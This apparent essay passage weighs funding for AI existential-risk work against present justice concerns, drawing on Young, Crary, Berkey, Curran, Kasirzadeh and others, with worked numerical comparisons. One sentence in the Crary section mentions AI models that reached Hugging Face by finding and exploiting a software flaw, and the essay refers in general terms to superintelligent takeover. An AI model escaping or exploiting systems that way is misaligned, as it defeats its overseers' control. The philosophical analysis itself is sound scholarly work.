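Tang considers a single general system governing society to be among the most dangerous ideas in technology, even if the system governs well, because people would lose the ability to govern themselves. This is close to the relational egalitarian objection to kind rulers who control the AI systems, and it supports spending on limits to concentrated power. Tang also reports an online exercise in which hundreds of AI agents, each representing one person's views, agreed on treating computing power as a public utility and on open-source transparency as ways to keep concentrated capital from capturing AI. This is weak evidence of what the public wants, because the agreement was among AI agents rather than the people they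 represented.

On sharing AI's gains, Tang warns in *Reframing Impact* (2026) that a country can receive computing power and still lose control of what the systems running on it are aligned to. Access would then leave the country dependent on others' choices. In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down*, a 2025 essay in AI Frontiers, Tang says that citizens, not corporations, should decide what "aligned" means.

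Finally, in online comments Tang argues that dealing with present harms such as over-reliance on AI would allow more time for alignment that is good enough and continuous. If so, a funder worried about loss of control should pay for more work on present harms. But Tang supports this mainly with personal experience of pandemic response and conversations with policymakers. The argument also doesn't depend on care ethics, so a utilitarian could accept it.

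Tang and Green also do not propose to replace technical safety research. RadicalxChange's *Civic AI Launches at Oxford* (2026) presents their project as the natural follow-up to Oxford's work on existential risk, and the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* describes existing methods as indispensable for technical safeguards. Citing civic AI as a reason to defund that research goes beyond what its proponents claim.

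### Can care rank the interventions?

Suppose a funder must choose between technical work to prevent loss of control over AI and payments to poor households out of AI profits. A follower of Noddings would ask who is in need and who is already looking after them. In Noddings's view, two funders who knew exactly the same facts might choose differently and both be right. She complains that Ross's list of basic duties gives no real guidance in concrete situations, but a funder could fairly make the same complaint about her ethics.

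Care can also favour whoever is close. AI researchers and their funders live mostly in a few rich cities, as do the people they love. If each of them attends first to those who can respond to their care, a farmer in Malawi may wait a long time for help. In *Starving Children in Africa*, Cassidy compares Noddings with Singer on this point, asking whether we are obliged to help desperately poor strangers and which philosopher gives the better account of that obligation.

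The best reply draws on Tronto and on Noddings's later essay. A public body is assigning responsibilities, not choosing whom to love, and it can investigate the questions raised by the phases of care: whether anyone has noticed the need, who is responsible for meeting it, whether the work is competent, and whether the people it is meant for say that it helps. A cash programme designed without consulting poor households would do badly on these questions. So would a slowdown that made no provision for patients waiting for treatments that AI might have speeded up.

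Technical work has trouble with the last question, since nobody can report that researchers saved her from a catastrophe that didn't happen. This shouldn't count heavily against the work, because parents vaccinate children who will never know which illness they escaped, and no care ethicist thinks those parents have failed to care.

These questions can expose a careless plan, but they don't show how to divide a budget between two careful ones. Defenders of care can point out that prioritarians can't rank anything either until they choose a function and a critical level. Once they have chosen, though, prioritarians can compare any two options whose effects someone has estimated. Care ethicists would leave many pairs unranked on principle, so a funder will learn more by asking them whether an intervention is good than by asking how it ranks.

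## Structural injustice and the choice of AI risk work

Tronto asks who has taken responsibility for meeting a need. Often nobody has, because nobody in particular caused the need. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the best-known account of such cases.

### Injustice without a culprit

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young tells the story of Sandy, a single mother of two whose landlord has sold her building to a developer. Flats near her job in a suburban shop cost too much, and she needs a car to get there from the cheaper areas. The waiting list for a housing subsidy is two years long. She finally finds a small flat, but she has spent her savings on the car and cannot pay the deposit of three months' rent, so she may soon be homeless.

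Young supposes that everyone Sandy deals with obeys the law and treats her decently. The developer is renovating a run-down building, the landlord wants security against unpaid rent, and homeowners elsewhere have chosen quiet streets with no blocks of flats. Together these choices leave anyone in Sandy's position a few setbacks away from losing their home, while others gain from rising property values. Young calls this structural injustice. The injustice is the vulnerability, so it would remain even if Sandy found a flat at the last minute.

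Courts usually hold responsible whoever caused a harm and could have avoided it, and absolve everyone else. Young keeps this liability model for crimes and other identifiable wrongs, but under it nobody is liable for Sandy's situation. She therefore proposes a social connection model, in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process, including Sandy, shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility is forward-looking and carries no blame for the past. People can fulfil it only by organising with others, since no tenant or landlord can reform a housing market alone.

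Nobody can work on every injustice they are connected to, so Young offers four guides for deciding where to act:

- Power: how much can you influence the process?
- Privilege: do you benefit from it, and could you give something up without hardship?
- Interest: do you stand to gain from changing it, as the victims usually do?
- Collective ability: do you belong to a group that is already organised and could act together?

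### A data worker in Nairobi

AI companies pay large numbers of people to label images and rate chatbot answers. Suppose Grace does this work in Nairobi on one-month contracts. The AI company gives the work to the cheapest contractor that meets its accuracy target. The contractor keeps contracts short because the company can leave at short notice. The government regulates lightly because it competes with other countries for these jobs, and subscribers choose whichever chatbot is good and cheap. Everyone has obeyed the law, but if Grace complains about having to read descriptions of violence all day, someone else will have her job next month.

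The AI company has the most power, because it could require longer contracts and pay for them. The contractor has less, since it would lose the work to a rival if it raised its price alone. Subscribers have little power but some privilege, and most could afford a slightly higher price. Grace and her colleagues have the strongest interest in change, and they know which changes would help. Unions may have the collective ability to act, and so may the AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, since those employees have already organised across rival companies about one problem and could do so about another.

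A foundation that funds technical work to prevent loss of control may also be connected to Grace, because some of that research relies on people who rate a model's behaviour. On Young's account, the foundation then shares responsibility for how the industry treats these workers. A prioritarian would look only at how badly off people are, and might find that a farmer in Malawi has a stronger claim than Grace. The screens in use also score an intervention by its effects on recipients, so two funders with the same moral views and options get the same answer, even if only one of them buys Grace's work.

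Young's model also fits the race to build more capable AI, in which companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone. Each may be acting reasonably given what the others do, while the Malawian farmer bears a risk she never accepted. Someone who follows Young could therefore support a coordinated slowdown without taking any view on the value of future generations.

In her foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects to separating responsibility from blame. She thinks that someone who has a responsibility to act but does nothing for years eventually deserves blame for those years. A separate problem is that the guides help each agent see where it could contribute but don't show how much a funder should spend on Grace's contracts and how much on preventing a catastrophe.

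### Crary's objection to the method

Many critics of work on existential risk from AI argue that the subject takes money, talent and political time away from harms that are happening now. They may also argue that those harms, or the people who suffer them, should count for more than they do in the arguments for such work. We can test the first claim by looking at budgets and laws, but the second needs an ethical argument. A utilitarian could accept the first and reject the second.

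The philosopher Alice Crary argues in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) that longtermists divert attention from present misery and are "shockingly dismissive" of hazards that could kill huge numbers of people without ending humanity. Her deeper objection is to their method. She thinks an uncritical attitude to existing political and economic institutions is part of longtermism's "philosophical DNA", inherited from effective altruism.

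Effective altruists at first compared single types of action, such as medical or educational programmes, by how much each improves well-being. Critics objected that this neglects the structures that keep producing suffering. Some effective altruists answered that they could in principle also evaluate social movements, or use the qualitative measures that sociologists use. Crary thinks this answer fails because they would still judge from a detached standpoint that is supposed to make value comparable everywhere. She argues that one has to know the history of the institutions involved, and how they work, to recognise what an anti-racist or Indigenous movement is protesting against. Unjust structures also tend to hide the suffering they cause, so someone who doesn't know that history will probably miss it.

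If she is right, adding a justice term to a screen won't help. Suppose the screen is used to rate a programme that brings more data work to Nairobi. A scorer who looks only at wages will record a gain under "justice". Someone who knows how monthly contracts became normal, and what happened to workers who tried to organise, may conclude that the programme makes people more dependent on distant companies. Raising the weight on justice from 5% to 50% would only increase the effect of the first scorer's mistake.

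This is a good argument against scoring by people who know little about the institutions they are judging. It is less convincing against scoring in general, because the second person could give a score too. Crary could reply that a score leaves out the reasons behind it and lets a funder trade the injustice off against something else. That is true, but a funder who refuses to use scores still has to fund some projects and reject others.

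Crary rejects effective altruism's method as well as its focus on extinction. Singer suggested that effective altruists could care about future people without making existential risk their priority, but Crary thinks this would leave the flawed method in place. She would also reject as confused the question of whether creating happy people is good in itself. In the prioritarian examples, the answer to that question determined whether preventing extinction came out as good or harmful. A screen therefore couldn't represent Crary as one more worldview with its own critical level, because setting a critical level means answering that question.

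She applies the argument to AI companies in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, a talk from April 2026. She distinguishes AI safety, which she says addresses only the existential risk from a theoretical rogue AI, from AI ethics, which covers harms such as biased algorithms, exploited workers and devastating energy use. She thinks longtermists help AI leaders portray the race for human-level AI as philanthropy and its current harms as minor. She recommends keeping private money out of journalism, politics and education, and protecting the university departments that study society historically.

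Crary's charge fits an executive who cites humanity's future as a reason to build faster and ignore workers like Grace, but not people who cite the same future as a reason to stop, since a slowdown would hardly serve the companies' commercial interests. She mentions one of these people herself, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants governments to halt AI research.

She also doubts that language models will become agents because, by her definition, an agent must be able to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. A system can be dangerous without meeting that definition. The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face in July needed only to find and exploit a software flaw.

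### Berkey's reply

Brian Berkey answered an earlier version of the complaint, about global poverty, in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2017). Critics said that effective altruists pay for bed nets and cash transfers when they should be changing the institutions that keep people poor. Berkey argues that no version of this critique is both plausible and inconsistent with effective altruism's core commitments.

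If critics mean that reform would do more good than bed nets, effective altruists can agree and fund reform. Suppose a sum of money could either help 10,000 people for certain or buy a one-in-a-thousand chance of a labour law that would help 50 million people just as much. Buying that chance would help 50,000 people in expectation, so anyone who wants to do the most good should choose it. Berkey accepts that effective altruists might even be right to spend most of their time and money on institutional reform. If critics mean instead that people should work for reform even when it has almost no chance of success and would do less good, he thinks their demand is implausible. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, similarly suggests that a doctor should treat a wounded soldier instead of only protesting against the war.

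Berkey adds that reform is so slow that many of the people it helps will not be today's poor. Someone who chooses reform over direct aid therefore can't claim that respect for today's poor requires that choice. He also points out that work on existential risk resembles radical reform, as both offer a small chance of an enormous benefit. Anyone who accepts such a gamble in one case, whether an effective altruist or a critic, should be open to it in the other. He sees no principled reason always to put reform ahead of both bed nets and work on existential risk.

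Young's account gives a partial answer, since people may owe more to those whose vulnerability they help to produce. A company that profits from Grace's insecurity has a reason to change her contracts that doesn't apply to preventing an asteroid strike. But this reason applies to particular people and organisations, and doesn't show that reform should always come first.

The philosopher Alexander Dietz instead reads the critique as a complaint that effective altruists neglect what people are obliged to do together. In *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2019), Berkey replies that other critics don't seem to mean this, because they reject effective altruists' conclusions about what we ought to do. In his earlier article, he also denies that, whatever the rest of the group is likely to do, a person generally has more reason to do her part in a collective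 duty than to help people in other ways. Young's fourth guide partly addresses this concern, because it directs people to groups that can already act together.

Berkey's reply works well against the claim that effective altruists can't support structural change, but it doesn't settle Crary's objection. He holds that what people have most reason to do depends on what the evidence suggests will best promote the right values. Crary doubts that people who use effective altruists' methods can recognise the evidence of injustice. A funder could test this by asking people who know an institution well to score the same projects as the funder's usual analysts, without seeing the analysts' scores. If the two groups gave similar scores, Crary's worry would matter much less in practice.

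### An exchange in a medical journal

In 2024 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published a critique of talk about existential risk from AI and a response to it. In the critique, *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argue that dramatic stories of extinction draw attention away from biased algorithms, false information, lost privacy and the unfair distribution of AI's benefits.

They also worry about who directs the attention. Tech leaders profit from AI, so they have a conflict of interest when they lead public debate about its ethics. A 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics principles found none from African or South American countries. Some people also hardly appear in the data. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate that a typical US home can produce ten data points a minute. A typical home in Mozambique produced none, and about nine in ten people there had no internet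 access. As data become more important to medicine and government, these households may fall further behind even though nobody decided to exclude them, which is the kind of process Young describes.

This evidence shows that some groups have little say over AI, but it doesn't show that concern about extinction is the cause. Jecker and colleagues also cite a *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists, in which 58% said AI tools can entrench bias and 55% said they could make fraud easier. The poll was about AI's growing role in science, so it is weak evidence of how the scientists would rank those problems against extinction.

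They also make separate claims about moral weight. They argue that if AI destroys humanity, the people who would have been born later are not wronged by never existing. This removes one reason to prevent extinction, but extinction would still wrong the billions of people it killed. They also suggest that *ubuntu*, an African ethic of solidarity, permits some partiality towards present people. But they cite another account of African philosophy in which past, present and future generations belong to one community. Someone who accepts that account might give people in 2300 more weight than a strict person-affecting view does, so *ubuntu* could support or oppose partiality towards present people.

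Jecker and colleagues call it inconsistent to halt AI because of existential risk while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections. They assume, without giving estimates, that each of these is at least as likely as AI to destroy humanity. Even if they are right, doing more about the other dangers could also remove the inconsistency. They conclude that people should take existential risk seriously alongside other concerns. In a companion piece, *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, they ask for attention to "AI justice" as well as AI safety, starting with the power of the largest AI companies.

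The response, *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity* by Law, Syropoulos and Earp, proposes a multigenerational bioethics that would consider present needs and future risks together and draw on several ethical frameworks. They recognise why critics are alarmed, since strong longtermism, taken to the extreme, could permit or even require people to neglect or harm much of the present population for the sake of enough future people. Multigenerational bioethics rejects the choice between ignoring the future and sacrificing the present. However, it doesn't specify how much present benefit to give up for a given reduction in future risk, which a funder with a fixed budget would need to know.

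Two of them had earlier questioned whether longtermists neglect the present. Syropoulos, Law and the psychologist Liane Young (2023) called the evidence for this charge "underexplored". Longtermists may care about people alive today as much as the general population does, or more. If so, it would be unfair to call them callous, but the claim about attention could still be true. Someone can care deeply about Grace and still give their whole budget to loss-of-control research because they think it will do more good.

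### AlgorithmWatch on what gets counted

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), Loi, Müller and Spielkamp set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. They say the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but rejects human-level AI as the sole focus of policy. They argue that people who treat such AI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it and ask only how to align it.

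Their evidence about attention is more concrete than Jecker and colleagues'. They report that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, and that in 2022 one of its fellowships placed an adviser with a US senator who later became one of the four leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that funders concerned with existential risk have money and access. To show that these funders displaced other work, one would also need to know what the senator would otherwise have done and what else the money would have paid for. For example, some of it might have gone to malaria nets and none to data workers.

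Loi and colleagues make an objection about moral weight that applies directly to robustness screens. They say that expected value calculations give too little weight to some moral views because these are harder to quantify, even though they are no less valid. It is easy to multiply a 1% chance of extinction by trillions of future lives, but a person's right not to be discriminated against has no unit, so a modeller has to invent a figure for it or leave it out. Once the right has a figure, a large enough benefit elsewhere can cancel a violation, which a Kantian would never allow. The calculation therefore favours some moral views over others, even if it looks neutral.

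Funders who respect rights could still take extinction into account by ruling out projects that violate rights and then choosing among the rest by expected value. This approach would usually permit research on loss of control. The objection is stronger against a plan that accepts the exploitation of workers or mass surveillance for the sake of safety.

Loi and colleagues offer alternatives such as assessments of how an AI system affects fundamental rights, tests of chatbots before elections in Germany and Switzerland, and investigations into data centres and the working conditions of people who train AI. This work addresses identifiable harms, and much of it would help people whatever happens with more powerful systems. But they do not estimate what it achieves per euro, so it is hard to compare with anything else.

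Loi and colleagues also suggest that longtermists overlook catastrophes with complicated causes. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against an existential threat. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, but acknowledge that their suspicion of a bias against such causes needs empirical research.

### Slow routes to catastrophe

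Kasirzadeh (2024) develops this idea in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. On the decisive hypothesis, existential risk from AI comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until something triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. Similarly, each emission of greenhouse gases seems minor, but together they can change the climate irreversibly.

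She uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance spreads through a network, and other parts amplify it. If enough damage builds up, another small shock can push the whole system past a threshold. In one of her examples, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions.

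Her main illustration is a fictional 2040 in which AI systems produce so much convincing false material that people can barely hold a rational public debate. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Any one of these problems might be manageable, but together they leave society little capacity to cope with the next shock.

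The scenario shows how such a collapse could happen without showing how likely it is. Kasirzadeh doesn't claim that every social harm threatens civilisation, and leaves open how to locate the critical thresholds. The value of preventing any one disruption depends on those thresholds. Suppose the number of equal disruptions needed to bring civilisation down is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000, and that 500 are going to happen. The chance of collapse is then 50%. Preventing one disruption lowers it to 49.9%. This one-in-a-thousand reduction is a thousand times as large as the reduction from Option X, the extinction project in the earlier prioritarian example.

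If the range instead runs up to a million, preventing one disruption lowers the risk by only one in a million, the same as Option X. Societies also repair damage between shocks, which would make each disruption matter less. So the accumulative hypothesis could make ordinary work on elections or surveillance very valuable to a longtermist, but nobody knows the numbers well enough to say whether it does.

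Kasirzadeh argues that the accumulative view can reconcile seemingly incompatible perspectives on AI risk. It removes part of the conflict over attention. If surveillance and false information could contribute to an existential catastrophe, people who work on them and people who worry about extinction have a shared reason to fund some of the same projects. They would still compete for money, since work on gradual harms might do nothing to stop a sudden takeover.

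The conflict over moral weight remains. A longtermist who accepts the accumulative hypothesis will rank present harms by how much each raises the risk of collapse. Attacks on power grids will come near the top and Grace's contracts probably near the bottom, because a society can stay stable and prosperous for a very long time while relying on insecure workers. Young would object to those contracts even if they made collapse slightly less likely.

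## The case for the present weighting

A longtermist can think Grace matters and still put her contracts near the bottom of the list. They might say that they have considered the moral views that would rank the contracts higher and found them unconvincing, or that these views, properly applied, wouldn't change what to fund. The second claim could hold even if the neglected views were true.

### Credence should follow arguments

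Popularity among effective altruists or their critics doesn't make a moral view more likely to be true. A funder who has studied contractualism and found serious flaws in it may give it little credence, even if many philosophers hold it.

Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes a case that looks like such a flaw. In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is right if it is permitted by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, and different people's objections can't be added together. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all 10 million people in a city. A government can either remove this danger or pay for a treatment that will save one dying patient, Donald. Protecting the city would save 5,000 lives in expectation. But each resident can object only to a 0.05% risk of death,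 while Donald can object to certain death, so contractualism requires the government to save Donald.

Curran agrees that this is hard to accept, and offers two replies. First, a government that runs many schemes against natural disasters can be almost certain that some of them will save lives, so it can justify the programme as a whole. Second, evacuation plans and earthquake-resistant buildings reliably work when disaster strikes, so they become more likely to save someone the longer they stay in place. She admits that, on the first reply, Donald would still take priority over a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives, and a useless scheme could pass if the government bundled it with good ones. A reader could reasonably finish her chapter less confident in contractualism.

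Critics can answer that much of the present weighting didn't come from this kind of examination. The Rethink Priorities staff member who was asked about Ross's theory didn't know it, so the theory's absence from the model can't reflect a judgement on its merits. Schmidt and Barrett wrote that almost no political philosophy explicitly engages with longtermist thought, which means few people had put the arguments from justice to longtermists, let alone answered them.

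Expert opinion is also better evidence than popularity. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, notes that partial aggregation has considerable support among philosophers. On this view, saving ten people from severe disability can matter more than saving one from death, but no number of headaches can outweigh a death. Heikkinen adds that partial aggregation has severe problems in cases with risk or repeated choices. Someone who hasn't worked through that debate still has a reason to give some credence to a view held by many who have.

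A funder who marks contractualism down because of Donald should also mark total utilitarianism down because of the Repugnant Conclusion. The argument justifies a low figure for a view only if someone has examined that view and put the favoured views to the same test.

### The argument from high stakes

Greaves and MacAskill think their conclusion doesn't depend on a high credence in utilitarianism. Many non-consequentialists believe that people don't always have to bring about the best outcome. They may have a prerogative, which is a permission to favour their own interests and projects. They may also face a side-constraint, a rule against treating people in certain ways even for the sake of a good result. Greaves and MacAskill argue that neither makes much difference when enough is at stake:

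1. If the stakes are very high, no serious side-constraint applies and any prerogatives are comparatively minor, people ought to choose one of the options that are close to best.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet all three conditions.
3. So in those decisions, people ought to choose one of the options that are close to best.

Greaves and MacAskill argue, in a separate argument, that the options close to best overall are also close to best for the far future. If that is true, people ought to choose what is good for the far future.

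The first premise requires only that smaller considerations give way in an emergency. Someone can accept it and still think that torture is always wrong, or that a parent may always save her own child. Most people think that Kant was wrong to forbid a lie that would save a friend's life, and that a government may ask citizens in wartime to give up luxuries and even risk their lives.

Greaves and MacAskill defend the second premise mainly by considering people who have already decided how much to give away. Switching a donation from one charity to another requires little sacrifice from the donor and normally violates nobody's rights. Wilkinson agrees in *How to neglect the long term* that such decisions do not conflict with common non-consequentialist principles. It is less clear how much a person or a society should give in total. Greaves and MacAskill answer that even if there is a limit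 to the sacrifice morality can require, rich societies are far from that limit.

Some critics would reject the argument before reaching either premise, because they deny that anyone can rank whole futures as better or worse. Greaves and MacAskill reply that these critics must still explain why minor duties give way when a huge amount is at stake, and that the explanation will probably lead to similar conclusions. I'm not sure it will. A care ethicist can simply say that a firefighter may break a promise to meet a friend because particular people need rescuing, which doesn't require ranking futures.

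### Where philosophers break the argument

*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) contains the argument alongside chapters by the philosophers Charlotte Unruh, Emma Curran and Stefan Riedener, who dispute its conclusion.

Unruh rejects the first premise. In passages quoted by the forum post *in defense of stakes sensitivity*, she says that people should help others often enough, but have no general duty to do the most good, even when it would require little sacrifice. The post describes someone with a finger on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning stranger. Refusing to press it because the rescue wouldn't advance music would be indecent. If a second button would support the arts, and only one of the two can work, some people may think that either choice is permissible. But if the first button would instead prevent a genocide, choosing the arts is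 plainly wrong.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the stakes never matter. But a funder who turns down work on extinction risk usually isn't choosing music instead. The money might save someone else's life, and Curran's objection is about that choice.

She imagines 100 million people who each have a 0.005% risk of developing a fatal disease. A cheap pill would remove the risk, saving 5,000 people in expectation, but the same resources could cure Arthur, who already has the disease, with near certainty. Contractualists can compare each person's prospects, in which case Arthur's claim is far stronger than any claim to avoid a 0.005% risk. If they look instead at who will actually die, the pill seems to do better, because about 5,000 people would die without it and contractualists may save the greater number.

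Curran argues that this second comparison doesn't help longtermists, because an asteroid or a rogue AI would kill either everyone or no one. If the disease worked like that, there would be no outcome in which 5,000 people died. Instead, 100 million people would each have a possible complaint of death, reduced by 99.995% because the pill would barely change the chance that the deaths happen. Arthur's complaint would again be the strongest. Curran reaches this result even though she assumes that future people have the same kind of claims as people alive now and that their number is fixed, both of which favour longtermists.

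Her objection is weaker against actions that greatly change the odds. An international agreement that cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 5% would give each person a claim a thousand times as strong as the claim to the pill. A strict contractualist would still put Arthur first, but the agreement would be much easier to justify than a single research grant.

Heikkinen explains why the first premise can seem obvious even to people who should reject it. In the usual examples, such as telling a lie to save ten lives, each person who benefits has at least as much at stake as the person who loses. We could instead imagine preventing every broken nail in history by leaving one person to die. However large the total at stake, many non-consequentialists would still save the person, because they care about how the stakes are distributed as well as their total.

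Greaves and MacAskill anticipated an objection like this. They argue that a person who votes, or who joined the British army in the Second World War, gives any one other person only a tiny expected benefit, yet may still have a duty to do it. Heikkinen replies that small benefits can matter when nothing weightier competes with them, but if voting meant leaving someone to die, the voter should save that person. In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. This is a substantial concession, because a funder who chooses AI research over medical treatment may be giving up such a chance. Heikkinen advises longtermists to argue against these views, since accommodating them would rule out almost all longtermist projects.

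A separate problem is that actions which affect the distant future usually change who will live in it. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen uses this to challenge the inference that we ought to do whatever is best. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* explains that people with extraordinary lives are no better off than if we had done nothing, because they would then never have existed. We might therefore raise the average well-being of future people without making any particular person better off. Mogensen thinks that doing so may be best but not obligatory. In a smaller example, Hiroko can have a mildly happy child or no child, and many people would say she does nothing wrong by having none.

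Greaves and MacAskill think this argument proves too much. Most of the expected damage from climate change will fall on people who aren't born yet, and climate policy also affects who those people are. If affecting who is born cancelled our duties to them, concern for well-being would give governments no duty to act on climate change. A Rawlsian can avoid this conclusion, because the duty to leave just institutions to later generations includes not wrecking the climate those institutions depend on. But that duty may not require us to ensure that there are later generations.

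Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, asks whether we should care as much about people in the far future as about people now. He accepts that kinship, gratitude or a debt of compensation can give us reason to favour some people, but he thinks we ought to care considerably about strangers too, and that a quadrillion strangers would outweigh almost anything. He therefore looks for reasons to care less about far-future people than about present strangers. One is that their lives may be so unlike ours that we can't genuinely appreciate what makes them good. Another is that anything we do for them affects them only through so many other causes that it adds little meaning to our own lives.

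This argument assumes that a good life consists of more than pleasure, since future pleasure would be easy enough to appreciate. It also gives no reason to ignore an AI catastrophe in the next few decades, which would kill people much like us. Riedener thinks the United States should spend more on AI safety. He objects only to letting the far future decide nearly every question, and to treating the Ukrainians under attack when he was writing as a mere tie-breaker.

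### Ord's five foundations

Greaves and MacAskill start from the value of the far future and ask whether other moral theories would let people disregard it. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord instead offers five moral foundations for concern about existential risk. People can reject some and still accept the rest.

| Foundation | Why a catastrophe would matter | Justice theorist | Care theorist |
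|---|---|---|---|
| Future | Humanity would lose everything it could still become | Only if just institutions must continue | Only if caring relationships must continue |
| Present | People alive now would die or lose most of what they value | Yes | Yes |
| Past | We would abandon what earlier generations left in our keeping | Yes, if the living owe something to the dead | Yes, if relationships can outlast death |
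| Civilisational virtues | A civilisation that gambles with its survival lacks prudence and patience | Yes | Yes |
| Cosmic significance | Humans may be the only beings who can understand the universe | Not on grounds of justice | Not on grounds of care |

The appeal to the past also has critics. Kaczmarek and Beard suggest that someone who makes a sacrifice for another person's good entrusts that person with a duty to get as much value from the sacrifice as possible. If so, we owe it to earlier generations not to let humanity die out. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns objects that something can make a sacrifice more worthwhile without being obligatory. She adds that assuming future people would benefit from being created begs the question.

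A theorist of structural injustice might ask who made the sacrifices. An enslaved worker whose labour built a city didn't entrust it to anyone. She may have a claim to repair, though, and extinction would leave nobody to honour it. This is a reason to keep humanity going that utilitarians would probably not think of, but also a reason to start that repair now.

The table supports defenders who say that concern about extinction isn't only for utilitarians, but it gives less support to the claim that extinction should come first. Riedener points out that in the standard argument, the far future seemed overwhelmingly important because so many people might live in it. Once the reason for caring about the far future no longer depends on their number, it becomes one serious concern among others. Of the five foundations, only the one that depends on the future gets stronger as the number of future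 people grows, and justice and care theorists can accept it only in a form that doesn't.

### Extinction would kill the worst off too

Defenders of the present weighting can also argue from the interests of the worst off. If AI killed everyone, a poor farmer in Malawi would die along with the shareholders who profited from it. Research that prevented this would protect her without anyone having to find her, ask about her income or get money past a corrupt official. On this argument, anyone who cares about the poorest already has a reason to fund work on extinction risk.

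This is true, but it doesn't show how strong the reason is. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, named after the Against Malaria Foundation, points out that for contractualists the strength of a person's claim depends largely on how much she herself can expect to gain. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion spent on AI risk work has a one in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, and $4,000 spent on bed nets saves a life. If that $4,000 protects 1,000 children, each child's risk of death falls by one in 1,000, so her claim to a net is 100 times as strong as her claim to the AI work.

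We can reach a similar result by adding up lives. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today, spending the billion dollars on AI work would save 80,000 of them in expectation, while spending it on nets would save 250,000. Suppose also that a tenth of humanity counts as the worst off, and that everyone who gets a net belongs to that tenth. The AI work then saves 8,000 of the worst off, and the nets save about 31 times as many.

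| Chance that $1 billion averts the catastrophe | Present people saved by AI work | Worst off saved by AI work | Worst off saved by nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 8,000 | 250,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 80,000 | 250,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000,000 | 800,000 | 250,000 |

Someone who thinks that AI is very dangerous and that money can greatly reduce the danger could therefore choose the AI work purely for the sake of today's poorest. This isn't far-fetched, since Greaves and MacAskill offer their figure as a lower bound. But the case then depends on the estimate in the first column, not just on the fact that extinction would kill everyone.

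### Should a small field specialise?

A defender might accept that justice matters greatly and still fund only work on existential risk, because many others already fund work on justice. Heikkinen observes that most philanthropic donations go to people alive now. Riedener cites an estimate from Ord's book that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million a year on reducing existential risk from AI. Riedener compares this with US aid to Ukraine, which had by then reached $68 billion.

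This is an argument about where an extra dollar does most good, which is different from how much each cause matters. Suppose that justice work matters 20 times as much as work on AI risk, but already receives $1,000 million a year while AI risk receives $10 million. Suppose also that returns diminish, so that the value of an extra dollar is

moral weight ÷ money already spent

An extra dollar is then worth 20 ÷ 1,000 = 0.02 for justice and 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1 for AI risk. The funder should give it to AI risk, even though justice has 20 times the moral weight. So we can't infer from a foundation's grants that it thinks little of justice. The foundation also can't give justice a low weight in its screen on the grounds that others already fund it.

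The argument also weakens as spending on AI risk grows. In the example, the two causes tie once that spending reaches $50 million, and after that the extra dollar should go to justice. Ord's estimate is old, and Open Philanthropy alone has directed $336 million to alignment research. Spending on justice is far larger than that, so AI risk may still be the more neglected cause, but a funder would need current figures to know.

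Critics also reply that "justice" is too broad a category. Billions of dollars for malaria and refugees don't help Grace or stop a small group from using AI to escape public control. If few others fund work on those two problems, the specialisation argument supports funding it. Specialisation also doesn't excuse a funder from considering justice within its own field. If two research projects would reduce the risk equally and one depends on people in Grace's position, the existence of Oxfam is no reason to ignore that difference.

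### Justice as a constraint

Defenders can instead treat justice as a constraint, ruling out unjust projects and then choosing among the rest by how much risk they reduce.

Greaves and MacAskill's argument already allows for this, because it applies only where no serious side-constraint forbids the act. They think their view would not justify atrocities such as the Terror in the French Revolution, even if it had helped to bring about liberal democracy. Constraints against acts that terrible may be absolute or nearly so, and there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of long-term good. The philosopher David Wiggins, as *in defense of stakes sensitivity* reads him, goes further and says that we have no reason of beneficence to commit an atrocity, so there is nothing for the constraint to outweigh.

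An absolute constraint answers the Kantian objection to assigning rights a numerical value, but it covers only part of what critics mean by justice. A constraint can require a funder to reject a project, but it can never require the funder to share AI's gains with the poorest, because leaving people poor doesn't usually count as violating a constraint. Constraints also work badly for structural injustice. Nobody in Grace's case has broken a rule, so a foundation that checked its grants for violations would find none.

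A critic could also question whether the money is the donor's to give. Greaves and MacAskill consider how a donor should use an "altruistic budget", which assumes that the donor is free to choose. If an AI company owes its data workers compensation, that money is not part of its altruistic budget, and the company should pay the workers before it gives anything to safety research. This constraint does move money towards justice, but it applies only to people and organisations with such debts, and they will often disagree about how much they owe.

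### Which arguments defend a low credence?

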